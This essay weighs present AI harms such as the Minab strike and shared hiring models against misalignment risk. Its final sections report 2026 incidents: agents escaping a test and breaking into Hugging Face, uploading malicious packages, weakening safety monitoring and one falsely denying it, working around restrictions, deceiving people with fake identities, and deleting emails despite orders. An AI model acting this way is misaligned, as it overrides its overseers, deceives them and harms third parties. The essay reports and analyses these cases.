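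Some officers at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Palantir's Maven software to flag outdated or inconsistent information. But Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting.

People still dispute how much AI is to blame. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people had made the mistake (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). The base was probably on a list of targets analysts had compiled over decades, and even an internet search could have revealed the school. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired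 general David Petraeus believes a person still made the final decision.

Claude's role is also unclear. Albergotti describes it as summarizing documents inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Accounts that blame people and those that blame overreliance on AI can both be right, because people left a wrong entry in a database and other people trusted a machine to catch it. Even a system that recognized every object perfectly could have passed on an old label that called the school a naval facility, so the US military's older figures on Maven's accuracy don't help much in explaining the error. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts.

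Better AI might well have prevented this strike if someone had used it to compare the target list with recent images. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

Even then, the total number of mistakes could rise. Suppose a military plans 100 strikes a day by hand and hits the wrong target in 1% of them, or one a day. If AI halves the error rate but lets the military carry out 1,000 strikes a day, wrongful strikes rise to five a day. Feldstein, whom O'Connor also interviewed, warns that operators now have very little time to check each target. A faster system can reduce the human review each decision gets, even when a person approves every one.

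In 2023 Richards and colleagues argued that flawed AI is more likely than superintelligent AI to contribute to mass deaths by accident. Minab roughly fits that prediction, and it supports Lennard's complaint that talk of doom distracts from AI in war. It provides little evidence about whether a more capable system would pursue its own goals, because nobody has suggested that Maven did.

### How shared models repeat the same mistake

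Hiring mistakes are far less deadly, but a model shared by many employers can repeat the same mistake at every company where a person applies. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20%.

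| Who screens the applicants | Average wrongful rejections per qualified applicant | Shut out by all ten, per million qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent screeners, each wrong 20% of the time | 2 | about 0.1 |
| One shared model, wrong 20% of the time | 2 | 200,000 |
| One shared model, wrong 5% of the time | 0.5 | 50,000 |

The first two rows have the same number of wrongful rejections, and an auditor who checked any one employer would find no difference between them. But the shared model gives all the rejections to the same people. In the third row, a much more accurate model helps most applicants but still shuts out 50,000 people whom independent screeners would almost never have shut out.

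In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary hiring decisions become a moral problem when many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, because an arbitrary rule can then exclude someone from a whole field of work. In their view, an arbitrary decision by one employer usually doesn't wrong the applicant, who can apply elsewhere. One remedy they discuss is adding some randomness, so that the same people aren't always rejected.

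Employers can also lose when they share a hiring algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, models two firms that rank the same candidates and take turns hiring. If each firm uses its own evaluator, the second gets a new assessment of the remaining candidates, but if both use the same algorithm, the second has to hire the next candidate on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can end up with worse hires on average than if neither had used the algorithm, even when it is more accurate than a human evaluator. Each firm may still do better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, and so have no reason to stop.

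Ten employers could try to avoid this by buying models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with similar designs tended to make similar mistakes. But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, more accurate models will make fewer wrongful rejections, but those rejections will be more likely to fall on the same people.

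The example makes the old system look better than it was by treating employers' decisions as independent. Human recruiters share prejudices, so all ten might have rejected an applicant with an unpopular accent without any software. Employers also give their models different instructions and job descriptions, which should make the results differ somewhat. The 20% and one-in-ten-million figures are therefore only the two extremes, and a fair comparison would be between the mistakes that models share and those that people share.

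### Whether newer models are less biased

Researchers usually test for bias in hiring by giving a model résumés that are identical except for the name, so any consistent difference in its results must come from what the name suggests about race or sex. In an influential older test, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found that the systems they studied favored résumés with white-associated names 85% of the time. Those systems matched documents to job descriptions and were not chatbots, so the figure isn't a good baseline for later models.

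Chatbots in later tests showed smaller and less predictable differences. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An et al., 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by having them score about 361,000 résumés. The models generally scored women higher than equally qualified men, but scored Black men lower than equally qualified white men. The paper estimates that these differences could change a candidate's chance of getting the job by one to three percentage points.

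In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that a simple instruction not to discriminate seemed to work in a simplified hiring test. But when they added realistic details, such as the company's name and a rule to accept only the top 10% of applicants, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared. The gaps favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the reverse of what most critics had warned about. They reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by altering how the models represented race and sex internally, which requires access to the models' inner workings.

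Models can also have preferences that older tests did not cover. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves. In the study's simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

Whether newer models are less biased depends on the measure. These later tests of chatbots didn't find the large preference for white-associated names seen in the 2024 test, but they did find smaller racial and gender gaps, whose direction varied with the setup. The more accurate models did worse on shared errors. All the models in these studies are at least a year behind the best ones in late 2026, so an employer can't assume that a current model has the same biases, or that it has none.

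Requiring a person to make the final choice may not do much to prevent biased decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. When the AI favored candidates of one race, people followed it up to 90% of the time.

An employer that finds a racial gap in its own screening can change the software or stop using it. But it can't tell whether other employers' software wrongly rejects the same people, because it sees only its own rejections. A regulator would have to compare decisions across many employers to find qualified people whom all of them had turned down.

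## Reasons to put present harms first that do not need weak AI

A regulator that compared rejections across many employers would need staff and money, and a government could spend the same money on testing frontier models for signs of misalignment. The evidence about hiring software shows that the regulator would have plenty to do, but it can't show that the regulator should come first, because it doesn't cover the value of misalignment testing.

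Suppose a town has forty house fires a year and an old dam upstream. The town can prove from its fire records that fires are a serious problem, but it can't decide from those records alone whether to spend its next $100,000 on firefighting or on the dam. It also has to inspect the dam and work out how much good each purchase would do.

A list of AI's present harms does not show that they should come before existential risk. The argument from weak AI gave a reason to put them first, which was that the chance of catastrophe was near zero. Häggström agrees that if existential risk were negligible, there would be a strong case for moving resources to other problems, but he complains that AI ethicists rarely explain why they think it is. Critics who accept that AI is capable need a different reason, and there are at least five they can try.

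### What a ranking has to compare

A simple formula shows what each reason would have to change:

value of one more unit of effort = probability × size of harm × share of the harm removed

A unit of effort could be a million dollars or a year of one researcher's time. The share removed is the fraction of the harm that one more unit would prevent.

The figures in this example are invented. A present harm is certain, so it has a probability of 1, and its size is 100. One more unit of effort removes 0.001 of it, so that unit is worth 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. A catastrophe would be a thousand times worse, at 100,000, but nobody is sure how to prevent it, so one more unit removes only 0.0001 of it. If the catastrophe's probability is *p*, that unit is worth *p* × 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10*p*. The two values are equal when *p* is 1%, and above that the next unit does more good against the catastrophe.

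| Assumption | Effort on the present harm | Effort on the catastrophe | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.1 | 10*p* | 1% |
| The present harm is twice as large | 0.2 | 10*p* | 2% |
| Effort on the catastrophe is a tenth as effective | 0.1 | *p* | 10% |

The formula applies to the next unit of effort, not the whole budget. If *p* is 5%, effort on the catastrophe starts out worth 0.5, five times as much as effort on the present harm. But people usually fund the most promising projects first, so each further unit tends to remove less of the risk. Once a unit removes only a fifth as much as the first did, the two kinds of effort are worth the same and it makes sense to fund both. The exclusive priority claim, that misalignment deserves almost no attention, is therefore true only if even the first few misalignment projects are nearly worthless, which is a stronger condition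 than misalignment ranking low.

AI progress alone doesn't determine the ranking, because it can increase both present harm and *p*. If employers and governments let AI make three times as many decisions, present harm might grow from 100 to 300. If the same progress raises *p* from 1% to 3%, the two kinds of effort are still equal. Progress can also reduce a harm, as when a more accurate model wrongly rejects fewer applicants.

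### Present harms are certain

The simplest of the five reasons goes:

1. AI is already causing serious harm.
2. An AI catastrophe might never happen.
3. People should deal with certain harms before harms that might never happen.
4. So present harms should come first.

The third step is hard to accept as a general rule. People insure houses that will probably never burn down, and a town that waited until there were no house fires before repairing its dam would never repair it. Certainty sets the probability in the formula to 1 but doesn't determine the other two numbers.

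Knowing that a harm exists also doesn't make it certain that more effort would reduce it. In one experiment, people given the final hiring decision often just followed biased software, although putting a person in charge had seemed an obvious remedy. An advantage of working on present harms is that researchers could discover this and look for something better, because the harm is already happening. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical analysis of three common objections, argues that humanity probably gets only one chance with superintelligent AI. That would make it harder to know which precautions work, but also more important to take some in advance.

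The argument from certainty probably gets weaker as AI improves. Present harms can't become more certain than they already are, while the probability of catastrophe could rise. It could also fall, if better AI helps researchers with alignment. Either way, the certainty of present harms supports giving them more attention than they get, but does little to show that they deserve more attention than misalignment.

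### Present harms fall on people with the least protection

In 2023, soon after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, Meredith Whittaker criticized him for saying on CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called the remark stunning, because AI's current harms fall hardest on groups such as Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers. She took Hinton to mean that the harms weren't existential for him.

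She explained her reasoning more fully to Slate, in an interview that *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* excerpts. Her argument is roughly this:

1. AI already threatens the lives and livelihoods of people who have little power to protect themselves.
2. The most privileged people don't face these threats.
3. A society that waits for a threat to privileged people before it acts treats everyone else's lives as less important.
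4. So society should act on present harms now.

In her words, waiting implies that threats to other people "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world".

This is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't show that present harms should come first, because a government can audit hiring software and study misalignment in the same year. To show that, a critic has to add that a harm matters more when it falls on somebody who is already badly off, a view called prioritarianism. If a critic counts such harms double, the present harm goes from 100 to 200, and the break-even rises from 1% to 2%.

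But extinction would kill the same people. Few of the world's eight billion people are technology executives, and in a catastrophe that left some survivors, the rich would probably do better than the poor. If the critic also counts the deaths of disadvantaged people double, the catastrophe counts for more too, and the break-even falls back toward 1%.

Whittaker's better response is that the people who set the priorities don't face the harms. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, most of them from the technology industry. African and South American countries were not represented at all. If the people in charge overlook a problem, some easy remedies are probably still untried, so the next unit of effort could remove an unusually large share of the harm. This strongly supports the modest claim and may support the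 comparative claim, depending on how neglected alignment research is.

Better AI could change who the victims are. More accurate face recognition should protect people whom the police now misidentify. The clearest fall in hiring so far has been among young people in office jobs, many of them graduates. If AI also replaces experienced professionals, the total harm will be greater but less concentrated among people with little protection, and critics will have to base their case more on the amount of harm.

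Whittaker doubted in 2023 that AI was powerful. She told Fast Company that there was no evidence of a "spark of consciousness" in large models and that people could still unplug the servers. But her argument about who suffers doesn't depend on either claim, so a critic who rejects both can still use it.

### Known remedies exist

Cities can require audits of hiring software. Legislatures can make agencies get a warrant before they buy location data, and police forces can tell officers to check an alibi before they arrest anyone on a face match. These examples suggest another argument:

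1. People already know how to reduce many present harms.
2. Nobody knows how to align AI that is much more capable than people.
3. Effort should go where it removes the most harm.
4. So the next unit of effort should go to present harms.

Some safety researchers would agree with the second step. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes a September post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that the company doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

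This is the most direct support for the comparative claim, because it concerns the share of the harm that effort removes. In the last row of the table, effort on the catastrophe is a hundred times less effective than effort on the present harm, and the break-even probability rises to 10%. A critic could then give catastrophe a 5% chance and still put present harms first.

Many AI researchers seem to have held a similar view. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The survey described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for, not what you want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other AI problems. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable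 to work on "today" than those other problems. They also thought machines had only an even chance of beating people at every task by 2047. Somebody who now expects that to happen much sooner has less reason to put the work off.

On the other hand, people can know a remedy and still be unable to impose it. Everyone may know how to audit hiring software, but if a legislature refuses to require audits, another million dollars of campaigning might achieve nothing. The lack of a known solution can also be a good reason to pay for research, which is how people got a polio vaccine.

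Jecker and colleagues point out that ordinary risk reduction also applies to AI catastrophes, so the contrast between known and unknown remedies isn't complete. They define risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. A safety culture reduces the hazard, building safety into a system early reduces exposure, and preparing for a crisis reduces vulnerability. They also warn that halting or slowing AI could deprive people of benefits such as new antibiotics. The formula leaves out these lost benefits, so it overstates the value of a pause compared with, for example, alignment research that doesn't slow AI down.

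It is hard to predict whether this reason will get stronger or weaker as AI improves. Better models could make audits cheaper, but they could also help with alignment research. Some current remedies will stop working, such as the union's argument against Politico, which depended on the AI tools being poor. Alignment could also get harder if people can no longer follow what a system is doing. The reason supports the comparative claim as long as the gap in effectiveness lasts, but it would support the exclusive claim only if alignment research were almost useless.

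### Identifiable people are responsible

Whittaker told Slate that the concentration of data and decisions in a few companies was not inevitable, because "We know who the actors are, we know where they live." This suggests a moral reason to act on present harms first:

1. Identifiable companies and officials are causing present harms and could stop.
2. People have a stronger duty to stop a wrong that somebody is committing than to prevent an accident that might never happen.
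3. So present harms come first.

Responsibility for a harm matters, but people who didn't cause it still have to decide where their own effort does the most good. If a factory is leaking chemicals into a river, its owner should stop the leak and pay for the damage, even if the money would save more lives elsewhere. The town still has to decide whether its only inspector should spend Monday at the factory or at the dam.

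Developers of frontier AI are also identifiable, and they might already be doing something wrong. Police stop drunk drivers who haven't hit anyone, because nobody has the right to impose that risk on other people. If AI companies are exposing everyone alive to a serious chance of death without their consent, that is wrong even if no catastrophe happens. So the argument from responsibility can support acting on misalignment too, if the risk is real.

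This reason may be strongest for courts, which mostly deal with harm that somebody has already suffered. It gives a prosecutor good grounds to put present harms first, but a foundation that funds research isn't limited in the same way. Tracing responsibility will probably get harder as AI agents make more of the decisions between an instruction and its result, although people will still know which company trained an agent and who used it. People already disagree about who or what was to blame for the strike on the school in Minab.

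### Concentrated power as the common cause

Some critics would rather not choose between present and future harms, because they think the same companies are behind both. Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* comes close to this view. The argument can be stated as follows:

1. The concentrated power of a few companies causes or worsens present harms.
2. The same power makes future catastrophes more likely, because nobody can force those companies to slow down.
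3. Effort against a common cause reduces all the harms it produces.
4. So people should start with corporate power.

Suppose a law that weakens the largest AI companies is 80% as effective against both the present harm and the catastrophe as direct work on each. With the starting figures, a unit of effort on the law is worth 0.08 + 8*p*, which beats both kinds of direct work when *p* is between 0.25% and 4%. Below that range, it's better to work on the present harm, and above it, on alignment. If the law is only half as effective as direct work on each, it never beats both. The argument therefore works only if the shared cause is an important part of each problem, and it appeals most to people who think catastrophe is neither negligible nor very likely.

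Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument based on human frailty rather than corporate power. Its defenders hold that AI threatens humanity only when combined with human failings such as recklessness, greed or poor foresight. Since people already have good reasons to reduce those failings, defenders see little need to devote many resources to AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing the failings would prevent many serious risks, but don't think the conclusion follows. Finding out which failings matter most may require studying takeover scenarios. If every possible disaster counts as an example of human frailty, the theory becomes true by definition and is no use for deciding what to do. And if defenders think working on both would take too many resources, they need to show that.

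The same objections apply to the argument about power. Breaking a leading AI company into three might reduce its political influence but leave three developers racing each other. Researchers would have to study how races affect safety to know whether the breakup had helped. The next section covers whether a model from a less powerful developer would be any better aligned.

The argument should get stronger as AI improves, since capable AI makes customers and governments more dependent on its suppliers. Jecker and colleagues suggest that the most promising policies reduce several existential risks at once, and that international solidarity might do this. But a policy justified by reducing misalignment risk supports only the modest claim, not the exclusive one. It also gives critics who put corporate power first a reason to cooperate with people who fear an AI takeover.

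### What experts think the probability is

Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues considered a future in which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the survey ran again in 2024 with 1,580 researchers, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

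Some prominent researchers sounded at least as worried in September 2026. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though he thought current models posed little risk. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Hinton telling the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

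Others give very different estimates. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The break-even point with the invented starting figures is 1%, which lies between these two estimates, so the two groups would rank the problems differently.

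There are good reasons not to trust any of these numbers very far. The surveyed researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give them the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why they differ. They also warn that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

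Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the survey's results soon after headlines gave a 5% chance of extinction. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods were. Some critics discount warnings from people who work for AI companies. That objection applies less to this survey because, according to Alexander, most participants in the 2024 round were academics with no company affiliation.

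The estimates also measure different things. Some cover only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of power. Some run to 2100, but Hubinger's covers ten years. Many include the risk that people deliberately use AI to make a biological weapon. That risk doesn't come from misalignment, so the *p* for comparing present harms with misalignment should be lower than the total.

Experts' broader beliefs about AI seem to influence their estimates of existential risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can always switch off and another that saw future AI as an agent that might resist. The least concerned experts knew the least about ideas such as instrumental convergence, the theory that capable systems tend to resist being switched off whatever their goals. The most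 concerned knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program, so the clusters may look different among AI experts as a whole.

Experts may also have underestimated AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts expected much slower progress than AI company leaders, who warned of imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A year later, Claude helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. This makes it harder to argue that experts in general exaggerate what AI will soon do, although it doesn't refute a 60% forecast, and progress in mathematics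 is weak evidence about takeover.

A critic can argue that an AI takeover is unlikely without saying that AI is weak. One way is to point out how many chances people would have to prevent it. Swoboda and colleagues write that people could decide not to build superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons or switch it off. Richards and colleagues relied on some of these options when they called extinction very unlikely.

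Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after superintelligence exists would help much, because a system that far ahead of people could persuade or manipulate them into letting it pass. The earlier checkpoints are more promising, but only if somebody acts on them. This is a problem for critics who also predict that AI companies will automate most work and that governments won't be able to stop them, because they are predicting that people will pass some of the checkpoints without intervening.

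### Objections to ranking by expected value

A critic can refuse to rank problems by expected value, which weights the size of each possible outcome by its probability. A court doesn't deny a defendant a lawyer because the fee would save more lives if it paid for malaria nets. If a person has a right to a fair decision about a job or an arrest, auditing the software that makes that decision is a duty, and the government shouldn't drop the audit just because another project has a higher expected value.

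Jecker and colleagues make a broader version of this objection, directed at longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. On this view, there could be so many future people that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would outweigh any harm to people alive today, which could seem to justify sacrificing their rights. They reply that no one is wronged by never existing. They also note that some African ethical traditions, such as ubuntu, put relationships and community before impartially adding up benefits and harms, and so may allow some partiality toward present people.

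These are reasonable objections to counting trillions of people who might never be born. They matter less if the catastrophe could happen soon, because it would kill people who already exist. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected 80 million deaths, even without counting future people. Living people also have a right not to be killed, so on a rights-based view there are duties to prevent both kinds of harm. Jecker and colleagues take a similar position. They want people to take existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns, and to share AI's risks and benefits fairly. Their claim is modest, though they add that some present duties can't be traded off against other goals.

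Another problem is deep uncertainty, which exists when people have no agreed way to work out the probabilities. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but as Jecker and colleagues point out, there are no such statistics for AI catastrophes. The other numbers are also guesses. If each of the three factors could be ten times too high or too low, the answer could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. Researchers also can't be sure that a project would reduce the risk, since work that makes models easier to control could also encourage companies to deploy them faster.

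This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to have calculated that alignment research beats auditing, and equally to a critic who claims the reverse. It isn't a reason to treat *p* as zero. Some rules for decisions under deep uncertainty are based on avoiding the worst possible outcome, which would put preventing catastrophe first. Others favor choices that turn out reasonably well under many different assumptions. Applying these rules would probably lead a government to fund both the regulator and the tests of frontier models, and to look for measures that help with both, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents.

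## Whether accepting capable AI also means accepting misalignment risk

The argument from weak AI implied, roughly, that AI could never pursue a goal, which would make testing frontier models for misalignment a waste of money. Critics who expect AI to replace office staff can't rely on that argument, because AI would need to pursue goals to do office work. If they still dismiss misalignment without another reason, they can be accused of inconsistency.

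The charge seems right, but its conclusion is modest. Someone can accept that AI is capable and still doubt that it would act against people, or that anyone would give it the chance. Similarly, a locksmith could burgle most of the houses on her street, but her neighbors don't worry because they think she doesn't want to and would probably get caught.

The charge also applies to some predictions much more than others.

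| What the critic predicts | What AI has to do | Does this contradict the argument from weak AI? |
|---|---|---|
| One hiring model shuts the same people out everywhere | Score a résumé | No |
| An agency reads a million people's messages | Many short, separate reading tasks | Hardly |
| AI investigates everyone the agency flags | Follow leads for hours and choose what to check next | Yes |
| Employers stop needing office staff | Run whole projects and fix its own mistakes | Yes |

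The argument that accepting capable AI also means accepting misalignment risk is strongest against people who expect AI to replace most workers or become indispensable. A critic who objects only to biased hiring software hasn't accepted any claim about AI's ability to plan.

Even careful skeptics now accept that AI has some of these abilities. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, joined three colleagues in criticizing Google's announcement that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long, and Google hadn't released the code. But they accepted that evidence was growing that agents can do certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

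### Whether people decide how much power AI gets

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-developed reason for ranking misalignment risk low without calling AI weak. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they argue that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

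A guide they published that September in AI as Normal Technology restates the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A new AI ability changes society only after companies build products with it and people and organizations adopt them.
2. Adoption is slow, because people have to change their habits, workplaces and laws.
3. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.
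4. So people have many chances to decide what AI may do.

Even if a model became better than any doctor at choosing drugs, it couldn't prescribe one until a legislature changed the law and a hospital connected it to the pharmacy. Making the model more capable wouldn't remove either requirement.

This reply doesn't depend on AI staying as it is. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people shouldn't adopt their view because a new model disappoints, or abandon it because of a breakthrough. Their main claim about safety is that people can control AI without aligning it, by keeping a system within limits whatever its goals are. For example, they can restrict what it can reach and monitor what it does. In the 2025 guide they wrote that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

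But the first step covers only AI that somebody has chosen to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in May 2026 that a human attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt it. The same is true of an agent that breaks into a computer system by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor treat their arguments about jobs and safety as separate, and say a reader can accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agreed with them about slow effects on work but not about risk.

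The reply also depends on people keeping the limits in place, and critics of corporate power can't easily assume they will. If these critics are right about the industry, the hospital will connect the model to the pharmacy because competing hospitals have done so, and the legislature will change the law at the industry's request.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens raises another objection, questioning the step from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is like past technologies". Gradual change gives people time to react, but we can't infer from it who will be in charge at the end. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis could be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

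### What AI agents did in 2026

The idea that AI is easy to control faced its first serious test in 2026. That March, a commentary in Fortune (2026) called rogue AI "no longer hypothetical". One of its examples was a safety director at Meta whose AI agent deleted her emails in bulk while she repeatedly told it to stop.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was far larger. OpenAI's agents broke in to find out how OpenAI was grading them on a test of cybersecurity skills. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the break-in. According to Phillips, the agents had been explicitly told not to use the web. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) quotes one agent's message: "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?"

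More cases followed. Researchers found that OpenAI agents had posted messages on other websites, and Fortune (2026) reported that these were probably a separate group that had permission to use the web and so hadn't needed to escape. Futrelle describes an attack on RubyGems, which distributes code to software developers. Researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages, but OpenAI insisted that their actions were "benign". Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16. Four days later, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI told ABC News that it had no satisfying explanation.

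Other developers' models behaved in similar ways. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) recounts a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents created fake human identities to deceive people. The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and its target was a real software project. The institute reported no resulting harm. It later replayed the scenario and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent, although when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

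On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that a review of its own records had found Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

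People disagree sharply about what these incidents mean. Rao describes two extremes in the dispute over OpenAI's agents, one that sees an early machine civilization and another that sees an ordinary security failure with badly isolated software. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, finds the explanation fairly mundane. An agent is a simple program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, and repeats the process.

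### Whether poor security explains the incidents

Many critics blame the companies. Boyan Milanov, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, argued in October that companies are responsible for failing to follow standard security practice. Gary Marcus told PBS that the lapses at OpenAI were "amateur hour". Security specialists told Axios that agents leaving a test environment was not new, and that they were surprised the labs couldn't see it as it happened (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026).

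The evidence that OpenAI was careless is strong. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, piece together a 64-day sequence from published reports:

- On May 26, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and going online without permission. It didn't shut them down.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
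- On July 5, another alert revealed a more serious intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI made partial repairs and restarted the work two days later.
- From July 10 to 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On July 20, OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. It shut down the research models on July 23 but found a last copy still running on July 29.

Nguyen and colleagues' account is worse for OpenAI than early reports were. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that staff hadn't noticed the agents' behavior for weeks, but Nguyen and colleagues report that some staff noticed it at the start.

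Nguyen and colleagues conclude that "misaligned" is the wrong word, because people at OpenAI set the goals and the safeguards. They worry that investigators who start by asking why a model misbehaved will build OpenAI's defense. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the case, and how they describe it could affect who pays. The argument is convincing on liability, because a company shouldn't escape blame by calling its own product unpredictable.

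But an incident can involve both negligence and misalignment. Even when a company is at fault for failing to contain an agent, the people at risk will still want to know how dangerous the agent is. OpenAI failed to stop its agents from attacking Hugging Face, and it also hadn't intended them to. An agent that pursues ends its developers didn't intend is misaligned by the usual definition.

Nguyen and colleagues also write that a model's outputs don't reflect any "independent intent, knowledge or agency". They may be right, but software can do unintended damage without any of these. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, describes the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released in 1988. It copied itself to about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm had no mind, and Morris was responsible for it, but he still lost control of it.

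A rough formula shows how the two explanations fit together:

successful breakouts = number of runs × share of runs in which an agent tries to break out × share of attempts that the safeguards miss

The figures below are invented.

| | Runs | Share with an attempt | Share the safeguards miss | Breakouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Careless company | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 50 |
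| Careless company, better-aligned agents | 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50% | 25 |
| Careful company, ten times as many runs | 10,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10 |

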